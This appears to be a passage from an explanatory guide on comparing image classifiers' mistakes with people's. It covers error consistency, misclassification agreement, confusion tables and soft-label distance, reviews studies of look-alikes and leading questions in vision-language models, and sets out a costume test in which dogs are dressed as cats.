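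How much the costumes matter depends on how often they turn up. If the shelter receives 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10 of costumed dogs a year, the 95% threshold leaves about 70 mistakes on the ordinary photographs and 4 on the costumed dogs. Staff would have to check about 1,600 ordinary photographs and about 5 of the costumed dogs by hand, but they wouldn't check the 4 dogs that the classifier had confidently labelled as cats.

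## Calculating agreement between classifier and people

A tester can start with raw agreement, the share of cases in which the classifier's label matches a label given by one of several people. It is simple to calculate but can be misleading, because it rises with accuracy even when the classifier and the people work in completely different ways.

### Why accurate observers agree anyway

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 95% of images correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They would therefore be right or wrong together on 90.5% of the images by chance alone.

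| Accuracy of both observers | Right or wrong together by chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 98.0% |

Agreement of 90% would be remarkable for two observers who are each 80% accurate, but it is slightly below chance for two who are each 95% accurate. (An observer here can be a person or a model.)

If "dog" and "cat" are the only labels, two observers who are both wrong about an image must have given it the same label, so being right or wrong together is the same as giving matching labels. With more labels, two observers can both be wrong about a dog but give different labels, such as "cat" and "fox".

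### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this chance agreement. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for two people sorting the same items into categories. For error consistency the categories are simply "right" and "wrong". If the observers' accuracies are p and q, then:

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

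error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top of the fraction is the agreement above chance, and the bottom is the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

In an invented test, a person classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a model classifies 80 correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The person and the model are both right or both wrong on 80 images, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. The counts are as follows, with those expected by chance in brackets.

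| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 (72) | 15 (18) | 90 |
| Person wrong | 5 (8) | 5 (2) | 10 |

The two observers both misclassified the same 5 images, compared with 2 expected by chance. The same raw agreement of 80% would give an error consistency of 0.60 if both observers were 50% accurate, but −0.11 if both were 90% accurate.

A negative value means the observers tend to fail on different images. Li and colleagues give −1 as the score of two maximally inconsistent observers, but that value is possible only if each is right on exactly half the images. In the invented test, the lowest possible score is −0.15, which would mean the person and the model never failed on the same image.

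Geirhos and colleagues treat shared mistakes as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. Two sorting programs can use different methods and still produce identical lists, so even a score of 1 would not prove that a classifier uses the same strategy as people. Shared lapses in attention can also raise the score. If everyone sees the images in the same order and tires towards the end, their mistakes will cluster on the last images, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant.

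### Unequal accuracies limit the score

The person in the invented test made 10 mistakes and the model made 20. Even if the model failed on every image that the person got wrong, it would fail on 10 more that the person got right. The person and the model could therefore both be right or both be wrong on at most 90 images, so error consistency cannot exceed (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62. With accuracies of 95% and 60%, the highest possible score is about 0.15.

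If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, the score is 0, because observed and chance agreement both equal the second observer's accuracy. If neither makes any mistakes, the formula divides zero by zero.

This limit affects how to interpret one of the best-known results. Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images, which combined one object's shape with another's texture, and counted the shape as the correct answer. The average error consistency was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. But people chose the shape for about 78% of the images and ResNet-50 for only 18%. With those accuracies the highest possible score is about 0.12, so ResNet-50 could not have come close to 0.331 whichever images it got wrong, and its low score mostly reflects how rarely it chose the shape.

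Differences in accuracy do not explain the whole gap between people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues also found a gap on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both about 96% accurate. That comparison is weak because it involved only two people and very few mistakes.

### How uncertain the score is

A few images can change error consistency a lot. If the person and model in the invented test had shared 4 mistakes instead of 5, with the same accuracies, the score would have been 0.15 instead of 0.23.

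Cohen's original formula gives a rough 95% interval. The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) / 0.26 = 0.154, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.23, from about −0.07 to 0.53. The data are therefore compatible both with no shared pattern of mistakes and with more consistency than people usually show with one another.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that this formula was later found to be wrong, although many papers still use it. The formula treats chance agreement as known, but the tester has estimated it from the same images. A corrected formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, gives a narrower interval here.

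| Images | Rough interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.07 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 to 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.30 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend bootstrapping, which needs no special formula.

1. For each image, record whether the person was right and whether the model was right, and keep the two results together.
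2. Draw 100 images at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate error consistency for the images drawn.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If the test includes ten photographs of each dog, the tester should draw dogs at random and include all ten photographs of each dog drawn. A dog with an unusually catlike face may fool both observers in all ten, so those photographs are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

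### Which published rankings survive

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the laboratory data that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues published in 2021. The original study tested 52 models and usually four to six people per condition. It averaged error consistency over people, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over the 17 sets of images. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation for each of 10,000 resamples.

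The main conclusion still held that people are more consistent with each other than any model is with people. Most of the finer distinctions between models did not hold, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The data therefore cannot show which of two adjacent models makes more human-like mistakes.

The broad order of the models was fairly stable across resamples. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. It averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. The paper describes this as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order, but by its own definition of tau the figure is 94%. About 80 of the 1,326 pairs would switch in a typical resample.

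Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, which includes error consistency among its measures. A version of CLIP kept first place, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are less certain because Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images. The researchers had to simulate them, and guessed each model's accuracy from the range that its score allowed.

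#### Planning a test

In Klein and colleagues' simulations, one observer copies the other's results on a fixed share of images, so it is right when the other is right and wrong when the other is wrong. On the remaining images, its results are independent. If the two observers are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied, so copying 30% of the results would produce a score of 0.3.

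The score is harder to interpret as the share of results copied when the model and the person have different accuracies. The 0.23 in the invented test corresponds to a model that copies 33% of the person's results, or to a person who copies 19% of the model's. The score always equals the share copied if the observer being copied is right on exactly half the images.

For that reason, the paper recommends images that people get right half the time for comparing several models of different accuracy. Its practical advice is instead to aim for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, which keeps participants motivated and still leaves enough mistakes to analyse. When accuracy is close to 100% and there are few images, some resamples contain no mistakes by one observer. These resamples score 0, which pulls the estimate down.

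Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer. With 400 answers, their simulated intervals were still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 data. Few testers will find 1,000 different images of something as unusual as a dog in a cat costume. A smaller test can still reveal a large difference, as long as the tester reports the interval and does not rank models whose scores are close.

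### Misclassification agreement

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. A classifier that calls a bear a cat gets the same score as one that calls it a book, although most people would find "cat" the more understandable mistake. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for a second measure, misclassification agreement, and compares it to marking an exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous. Similarly, when people and a classifier both call the costumed dog a cat, they may share a misunderstanding, or the image may be ambiguous.

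To calculate it, the tester keeps only the images that both observers got wrong and finds the share on which they gave the same wrong label. The published measure then corrects this share for chance with the same formula as before:

misclassification agreement = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

The share of images on which two observers would agree by chance depends on how often each of them uses each label. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the two observers' rates of use for each label, then adds up the products.

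In a hypothetical test, a person and two classifiers, A and B, label 1,000 photographs of dogs dressed as other animals. The person is right on 900, and each classifier is right on 800. The person and classifier A are both wrong on 50 photographs, as are the person and classifier B. In each set of 50, each observer answers "cat" 25 times, "fox" 15 times and "rabbit" 10 times. The share of matching answers expected by chance is therefore 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

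| Compared with the person | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Shared mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Same wrong label | 40 (80%) | 19 (38%) |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.68 | 0 |

Both classifiers misclassify the same number of images that the person also gets wrong, but only classifier A tends to mistake a dog for the same animal as the person does.

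Error consistency and misclassification agreement also differ in real data. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues found that on some very low-contrast images, people had exceptionally high error consistency with each other but low misclassification agreement. People evidently agreed about which images were too faint to recognise, but guessed differently. In the moderately difficult range, noise and blur produced similar error consistency between people, but noise produced much higher misclassification agreement. The researchers suggest that some distortions contain a "false lead", which hides the right answer and also makes one particular wrong answer look likely. A false lead can also be deliberate, as when a dog is dressed in a cat costume.

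Misclassification agreement has two drawbacks for a costume test. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", two observers who both mislabel a dog must both have said "cat", so the tester learns nothing from their agreement. Even with more labels, if both observers answer "cat" on every shared mistake, the share of agreement expected by chance is 1 and the formula for the corrected score divides zero by zero. The tester should therefore offer several labels, use several kinds of costume, and report the uncorrected share of agreement alongside the corrected score.

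The measure also needs a lot of images. In the earlier test of 100 images, the classifier and people shared only 5 mistakes, far too few for a reliable score.

### Comparing patterns of confusion

If the people and the classifier have not seen the same images, or only a summary of their mistakes is available, the tester can compare confusion tables, which list how often an observer gave each label to each true category. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues leave the correct answers out of these tables, because two accurate observers would have so many that their tables would look alike whatever mistakes they made.

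For each true category, the tester converts the two observers' counts of wrong labels into shares and measures how far apart the two sets of shares are. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two sets and measures how far each is from that average. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no label in common.

Suppose that when people mislabel a dog, they answer "cat" 80% of the time and "fox" 20% of the time. A classifier that answers "cat" in 70% of its mistakes on dogs and "fox" in 30% is at a distance of 0.01 from people, and one that answers "cat" in 20% and "fox" in 80% is at a distance of 0.28. The tester then averages the distances over all the true categories, giving more weight to categories with more mistakes.

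The weights in the 2024 paper are raw counts of mistakes, so a test with twice as many images would give about twice the distance. In their later paper, Xu and colleagues divide the weights by the total number of mistakes, which removes this problem. They also add 0.5 to every count so that an empty cell does not distort the shares. With 16 labels, that adds 8 imaginary mistakes to each category. If observers each made only two real mistakes on dogs, the imaginary mistakes outnumber the real ones, and any two observers will look similar.

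A match between confusion tables is weaker evidence than a match on individual images. If a person mistakes ten fluffy dogs for cats and a classifier mistakes ten short-haired dogs for cats, their tables are identical even though they never failed on the same dog. But the tables are a workable substitute when nothing better is available. Xu and colleagues found that both of their measures correlated strongly with comparisons of what happens inside the models, and that misclassification agreement correlated more strongly.

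### Distance from a soft label

All the measures so far reduce the classifier's output to one label. A classifier that gives "cat" 51% and one that gives it 98% get the same score. A tester who has a soft label from people can compare it with the classifier's full set of probabilities.

A common way to do this is cross-entropy, which also serves as a training penalty. For each label, the tester multiplies the share of people who chose it by the negative natural logarithm of the classifier's probability for it, then adds up the results. For the invented soft label of 70% dog and 30% cat:

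distance = −0.7 × ln(probability of dog) − 0.3 × ln(probability of cat)

| Classifier's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Above the minimum | Difference in the share for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1.8%, cat 98.2% | 2.82 | 2.21 | 68 points |
| Dog 11.9%, cat 88.1% | 1.53 | 0.92 | 58 points |
| Dog 98.2%, cat 1.8% | 1.22 | 0.61 | 28 points |
| Dog 60%, cat 40% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| Dog 70%, cat 30% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 points |

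A classifier that matches people exactly still scores 0.61, the minimum for this image, because cross-entropy includes the people's own disagreement. If everyone had answered "dog", the minimum would be 0. So scores from two sets of images are comparable only after the tester subtracts each image's minimum.

The classifier in the third row gives the majority's label, but its cross-entropy is still 0.61 above the minimum because this measure heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer that 30% of people chose. Cross-entropy is infinite if a classifier gives a probability of exactly 0 to a label that even one person chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, and the plain difference in shares is easier to explain to people who do not work with logarithms.

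The second row shows the first classifier after temperature scaling with a constant of 2. The correction cut the cross-entropy nearly in half without changing the label on any image. A developer could therefore make a classifier look more human on this measure just by lowering its confidence. The tester should apply the same correction to every classifier, choose the constant on separate images, and report label agreement as well.

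### People as the baseline

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. An error consistency of 0.35, on a scale that ends at 1, is close to the level between people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts that level at about 0.39 for the 2021 laboratory data. The paper also measures models against CIFAR-10H, a collection of many people's answers to the same CIFAR-10 pictures. Two independent groups of people had a cross-entropy of 0.55 with each other on this data, so a model with 0.60 would be doing well.

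To get a baseline, the tester calculates the same score for every pair of people on the same images and averages the results. Ten people make 45 pairs. The classifier should be scored the same way, by averaging its scores with each of the ten people. Scoring it against their majority vote would apply a different standard, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. For example, if three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

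For soft labels, the tester can split the people at random into two equal groups, measure the distance between the two groups' soft labels, and repeat with other splits. Each group should be about as large as the group whose soft label is compared with the classifier's output, since small groups differ more by chance.

Human-human agreement also differs between kinds of image, so each level of difficulty needs its own baseline. Dividing the classifier's score by the baseline, as Xu and colleagues do in their later paper, makes the levels easier to compare. The ratio becomes useless when people barely agree with each other. For example, a classifier with a score of 0.02 and a baseline of 0.01 would appear to agree with people twice as well as they agree with each other, even though there is almost no agreement in either case.

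Agreement between people can also be too high a baseline for a fair comparison with a model. Klein and colleagues note that people's accuracies tend to be closer to each other than to a model's, so differences in accuracy limit the agreement scores between people less than those between a person and a model. The tester should report the accuracies and the highest possible score next to each result.

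A classifier can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so human-human agreement is not a ceiling, although researchers often call it one. If 70% of people label an image "dog" and 30% label it "cat", two people chosen at random give the same label 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A classifier that answers "dog" matches a random person 70% of the time. Its agreement is higher because it always gives the majority label, and 30% of people don't.

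### When no label is correct

Error consistency and misclassification agreement both require a correct label for each image. The costumed dog may not have one if people disagree or the tester has not decided whether the label should describe the animal or its appearance. In that case, neither measure can be calculated.

A tester could declare one answer correct, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the shapes in their cue-conflict images. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", error consistency is the same whichever is declared correct. Switching the correct answer makes both observers' right answers wrong and their wrong answers right, so they are still right or wrong together on the same images. With three or more labels, the choice can change error consistency. Accuracy depends on the choice however many labels there are.

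To measure label agreement, the tester counts how often the classifier and a person gave the same label, then corrects for chance by applying Cohen's kappa to the labels. Suppose a person labels 70 of 100 costume photographs "dog" and 30 "cat", while a classifier labels 40 "dog" and 60 "cat". By chance they would match on 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of the photographs. If they actually match on 60%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.26.

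If the person answers "dog" to every photograph, kappa is 0 for any classifier that answers "cat" at least once. The tester should therefore mix in cats and dogs without costumes, and cats dressed as dogs, so that no single answer is right for every photograph. Reporting agreement on the costumed animals separately also helps, because easy photographs can hide disagreement about the difficult ones.

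If the classifier can abstain, the tester can treat "no answer" as an extra label and give people a matching "can't tell" option. Dropping the images on which the classifier abstains would raise its agreement score if it tended to abstain when it was likely to disagree with people.

Soft-label distance also works without a correct label, provided that everyone understood the question in the same way.

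### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Needs a correct label? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do the classifier and a person give the same label? | Raw label agreement | No | Rises with accuracy, even if mistakes are unrelated |
| Do they give the same label more often than chance would produce? | Cohen's kappa on the labels | No | Uninformative if one observer always gives the same label |
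| Do they fail on the same images? | Error consistency | Yes | Limited by unequal accuracies, and very uncertain with few images |
| When both fail, do they choose the same wrong label? | Misclassification agreement | Yes | Needs at least three labels and many shared mistakes |
| Do they confuse the same categories? | Distance between confusion tables | Yes | Can match even if the mistakes are on different images |
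| Do the classifier's probabilities reflect how people's answers are divided? | Soft-label distance | No | Changes with the classifier's overall confidence |
| Is the classifier's score high or low for this kind of image? | The same measure calculated between people | As for that measure | Needs several people to label the same images |

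## Testing disguises, toys and other look-alikes

There seems to be no published collection of photographs of animals dressed as other animals, so a tester cannot look up how existing models handle the dog in a cat costume. The closest evidence comes from tests with look-alikes, such as a toy cat or an empty cat costume, which resemble members of a category without being members. The costumed dog is a more awkward case because it is both a look-alike cat and a real dog.

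### Real things and look-alikes in CLIP

In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) tested whether CLIP can tell real things from look-alikes. They collected roughly 700 images of look-alikes and 500 of real things, in 16 categories including cats, dogs, spiders, cars and houses. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and examples of pareidolia, which is seeing a familiar form in something unrelated. They varied material, colour, viewpoint and lighting so that none of these alone would show whether an image was of a real thing or a look-alike.

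The first test used CLIP in the ordinary way, comparing each image with two sentences. For a picture from the cat category, these were "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat". The sentence that CLIP scored as the closer match was correct for 81% of the images. Seven other wordings of the look-alike sentence gave accuracies between 59% and 77%. About 58% of the images are look-alikes, so a program that always answered "look-alike" would do almost as well as the worst wording.

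#### The look-alike direction

Cohen and colleagues used a version of CLIP that turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. They looked for a consistent difference between the lists for real things and those for look-alikes.

1. For each category, average the lists of the real images, and separately average the lists of the look-alikes.
2. Subtract the real average from the look-alike average.
3. Average these differences over every category except the one under test. The result is the look-alike direction for that category.
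4. Measure how closely a new image's list aligns with the direction. If the alignment is at least 0.22, call the image a look-alike.

As a simplified example, suppose each list has two numbers and there are three categories. The difference is (1, 3) for dogs and (3, 1) for horses, so the direction for testing cats is their average, (2, 2). A cat picture at (3, 1) has an alignment of 0.89 with that direction and counts as a look-alike, while one at (3, −2) has an alignment of 0.20 and counts as real.

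With the real lists, this method was right for 87.8% of the images without using any sentences. No cat picture had contributed to the direction for cats, so part of the difference between real things and look-alikes must be the same across categories.

Combining the two methods worked better still. The researchers moved the "real" sentence's list away from the look-alike direction and the look-alike sentence's list towards it, then compared the image with both. This raised the score for the best pair of sentences from 81% to 89%, and for a poor pair from 61% to 94%. A single sentence combined with a large share of the direction reached about 95%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers report the best of several cut-offs and shifts.

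#### What CLIP holds and what it uses

CLIP's lists evidently contain more information about whether a thing is real than the usual sentences reveal. Someone who uses CLIP to sort pets compares each picture with "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", which doesn't test whether the animal is real.

The same thing happened when Cohen and colleagues used CLIP to search a large collection of web images and asked online workers to judge the five best matches for each category. With the query "an image of" followed by the category, only 24% of the results showed the real thing. Shifting the query away from look-alikes raised this to 83%. The best unshifted query, "a photo of a real cat" and its equivalents for other categories, reached 66%. Searches for look-alikes also improved, but usually by less. For "an artificial cat" and its equivalents, the share of correct results rose from 46% to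 53%.

Drawings and toys tend to have smooth surfaces, simple outlines and plain backgrounds, so the direction may represent some mixture of these features rather than whether an object is real. A dog in a costume has real fur and ears made of felt, so its score is hard to predict.

The directions for cats and dogs are each averages over 15 categories, 14 of which are the same, so the two directions must be very similar. The costumed dog will therefore get nearly the same score for "real cat or look-alike cat?" as for "real dog or look-alike dog?", but the right answers are opposite because it is a look-alike cat and a real dog. Unless its score is very close to the cut-off, the direction alone will get one of them wrong. The combined method could in principle get both right, because its sentences name the category.

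Cohen and colleagues also gave CLIP the category in advance, so it did not have to distinguish a cat from a dog. They tested one small version of CLIP, a model from 2021. Their result shows that this version contains usable information about look-alikes. Newer models may contain more, or use it better by default.

### Faces in objects, and the same objects without the face

An electrical outlet can look like a face, and people who see the face still know that nobody is there. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested six models on 4,536 photographs of such objects. Annotators had already judged 1,114 of the faces to be human-like and 3,408 to be something else, such as an animal or a cartoon character.

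The models had to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. In the main version of the test, the instructions defined "human" as "a human face" and described animal, cartoon and alien as kinds of face too. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and the larger of two CLIP models answered "human" for 45% to 56% of the faces that people did not consider human-like. A conventional face detector reported a face in only about 1% of the regions.

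Those answers alone don't show that the face-like arrangement caused them. Chen and colleagues therefore took 400 of the photographs and made three comparison images from each: a piece of the background, the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch in the region's average colour. The table gives the share of "human" answers.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
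|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Vision transformer without text | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 gave fewer "human" answers once the face was gone. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every plain patch. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person each time. It also answered "human" when they gave it the question without an image, so the answer came from the text of the question.

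Both CLIP models chose "human" most often, or tied for most often, for shuffled tiles, probably because the sentence for "other" was "none of the above", which doesn't describe anything a picture could match. When Chen and colleagues used four sentences per category, with concrete ones for "other" such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the smaller CLIP's "human" answers for shuffled tiles fell from 86% to 22%.

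Changing the wording also had large effects on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but hardly any on SmolVLM. When the prompt gave only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11% of the face-like regions. When the prompt hinted that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and defined "human" more broadly, it answered "human" for 96% of those regions and for every plain patch. Chen and colleagues say that several models treat a face as a human face by default. The figures support this for questions that mention faces, but much less for questions that don't. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

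In a costume test, the equivalent of the shuffled face is a costume without the animal. If a model labels an empty cat costume or a blank picture "cat" as often as it does a dog in the costume, we can infer little about the dog from that label.

### Animals with an extra leg

A model may also answer from what is usually true of a category instead of what the picture shows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with pictures of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. An image generator had added the extra leg, and people checked that it was clearly visible in every picture.

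Five commercial models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) counted the legs in the altered pictures. Their average accuracy was 2.1%. GPT-4.1 did best with 9.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero. On a sample of unaltered pictures, all five got every count right.

The animals were one of seven tasks, along with altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models' accuracy averaged 17.1% over all seven, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. When asked yes-or-no questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right for every original picture but for only 25% of the altered ones. Telling them to double-check, telling them to rely only on the picture, and giving them examples of altered animals all helped very little.

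Poor counting explains some of the commercial models' low scores. Models trained to count averaged 36%, about twice the average of the five commercial models. People with a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the tasks are not trivial for them either.

Vo and colleagues also trained a simple program to read the leg count from the output of the part of a vision-language model that processes the picture, and it was right 95.3% of the time. As with CLIP, the information was available inside the model but did not reach the answer. However, the program was trained for this one task, and outsiders cannot inspect commercial models in this way, so Vo and colleagues presumably used other models. The result does not prove that the same thing went wrong in the five models that did so badly.

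Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, but the scores may now be out of date. On 21 October 2026, AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compares AI models, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on what seems to be the same benchmark. The site compiles its scores from public evaluations, and the testing conditions may have differed, so the figure is only a rough sign of progress. Even so, the 2.1% is not a reliable measure of how current models perform.

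The costume could cause this kind of mistake in either direction. Pointed ears, whiskers and a striped tail are typical of cats, so a model might answer "cat". But if most of the dressed-up pets in its training pictures were dogs, it might answer "dog" for any pet in a costume, and so label the costumed dog correctly without having recognised it.

### Questions that suggest an answer

In *PVFH-Bench* (October 2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues measured what happens when a question assumes that something absent from a picture is there. For each of 258 photographs, they named an object that was present and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They tested ten vision-language models, five of them both with and without explicit reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over the resulting 15 runs.

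| Type of question | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About the object that is present | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| About the similar object that is absent | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Takes an unrelated absent object for granted | Is the television on the left or the right? | 72.8% |
| Takes the similar absent object for granted | Is the magazine on the left or the right? | 43.5% |

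For the last two types, a model had to point out that the thing was not there. Resemblance and a leading question each caused errors, and the two together caused far more. Asking "What is the cat doing?" about the costumed dog would combine them, which is the worst of the four cases.

Wang and colleagues tested five models with and without explicit reasoning, and found that reasoning lowered accuracy on the hardest questions from 60.9% to 40.2%. Earlier, Vo and colleagues had found that accuracy on altered images rose as models reasoned for longer, then fell. Testers should therefore report whether reasoning was on. One weakness of Wang and colleagues' study is that one Qwen model selected the pairs of objects and another graded the answers, although the drop in accuracy caused by resemblance was almost the same with an independent grader.

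Text around the picture can have a similar effect. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (September 2026), Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models conflicting information in images and text, and many answers copied the text. A photograph of the costumed dog should therefore not come with a caption, file name or shop label that mentions a cat.

Even a neutral question works only if the model uses the category words as people do. Rane, Lake and Griffiths tested this in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members* (May 2026) with questions that people would find absurd, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" Sensible questions like "Is a car a vehicle?" are less revealing, because a model can answer them by repeating patterns from its training text. The researchers took their categories from a classic study by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn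 Mervis, and compared the models' answers with people's.

Some models put "words" in categories such as vehicles and clothing. Others put non-weapons in the weapons category or called several vegetables fruit. The vegetables may be a less serious disagreement, since a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. The models were answering questions about concepts, so their answers don't show how they handle pictures. But a costume test could easily include a few absurd questions, such as "Is this a vehicle?" for a dressed-up dog, to reveal problems that the costume did not cause.

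### A costume test

The test needs six kinds of photograph, combining two animals and two costumes. The right-hand columns show the answers people would presumably give if the costumes are convincing.

| Photograph | What is it? | What does it look like? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, undressed | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, undressed | Cat | Cat |
| Dog dressed as a cat | Dog | Cat |
| Cat dressed as a dog | Cat | Dog |
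| Empty cat costume | No animal | Cat |
| Empty dog costume | No animal | Dog |

The empty costumes should have cushions inside to keep their shape. A costume worn by an animal must leave enough of the animal visible for people to recognise it, because a completely covered dog has no visible features for a model to detect.

"What animal is this?" works for a shelter's photographs, but for an empty costume it is a leading question of the kind that Wang and colleagues studied, because it implies that there is an animal. A safer version is "Is there a real animal in this picture? Answer dog, cat, both or no animal." The second question could be "Whatever it really is, does this look most like a dog, a cat or neither?" People and models should get the same wording and options. The tester should also shuffle the options, because Qwen2-VL chose whichever category name came last when it was given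 the bare names without an image. Each question to a vision-language model should start a new conversation, since the first answer may affect the second, as Deák suggested it does with children.

CLIP needs a separate set of sentences for each question. For the first question, they could be "a photo of a real dog", "a photo of a real cat" and "a photo of an empty pet costume". The third is better than "no animal" because it names something that a picture can match. For the second question, they could be "an image of something that looks like a dog" and "an image of something that looks like a cat".

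An ordinary classifier cannot take a question as input. It gives a costumed animal a single label, which can match people's answer to only one of the two questions. The test can show which answer the label matches, but not whether the classifier could answer both questions.

#### Controls for clothing and for guessing

A model might go wrong simply because the dog is wearing clothes, whatever they look like. To check this, the tester can also photograph each dog in a plain coat made of the same cloth as the costume, but with no false ears, whiskers or tail. In an invented example, a model answers "cat" to the first question for 2% of undressed dogs, 12% of dogs in plain coats and 62% of dogs dressed as cats. Clothing then accounts for 10 percentage points of the increase, and the cat-like parts of the costume account for another 50.

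The tester should also ask both questions with a blank picture, and again with no picture. Any answer other than "no animal" or "neither" shows which answer the model tends to give without visual evidence.

A test should include both dogs and cats and score them together. A model that answers "dog" for every pet in a costume would get a perfect score on a test with only dogs dressed as cats, even though it would misidentify every cat dressed as a dog. One remedy is to group the photographs in threes, with a dressed dog, a dressed cat and an empty costume, and to pass a group only if the model answers the first question correctly for all three. Random guessing among four options would pass 1 group in 64, or about 1.6%.

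### What each pattern of answers would mean

Each cell in this table gives the answer to "What is it?" followed by the answer to "What does it look like?" The patterns apply only if the model labels the animals correctly when they aren't disguised.

| Dog dressed as a cat | Cat dressed as a dog | Empty cat costume | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | Cat, dog | No animal, cat | The model separates what a thing is from how it looks |
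| Cat, cat | Dog, dog | Cat, cat | It answers both questions from appearance |
| Dog, dog | Cat, cat | No animal, neither | It answers both questions from the animal, or the costumes are unconvincing |
| Dog, cat | Dog, dog | Dog, cat | It answers "dog" for any pet costume |
| Dog, cat | Cat, dog | Cat, cat | It recognises an animal it can see, but takes an empty costume for a real one |
| Dog, cat | Cat, dog | Dog, cat | It may assume that whatever is dressed as a cat must be a dog |

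People's answers help the tester choose between the two explanations in the third row. If most people say that the dressed dog looks like a cat, the costume works and the model has failed to answer the second question. If most say it looks like a dog, the tester needs a better costume.

The last row is the easiest to miss, because the model names both dressed animals correctly. It could do so by recognising the costume and naming the other animal. An answer of "dog" for the empty costume would reveal this. A cat dressed as a cat would be an even better check, because a model with this habit would answer "dog" even though both the animal and the costume suggest "cat".

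The second row has two possible causes. The model may have lost the information about the species, or it may still contain the information but not use it, as the version of CLIP in Cohen and colleagues' study did with look-alikes. A tester with access to the model's internal lists of numbers can have a simple program try to sort the dressed animals by species from those numbers.

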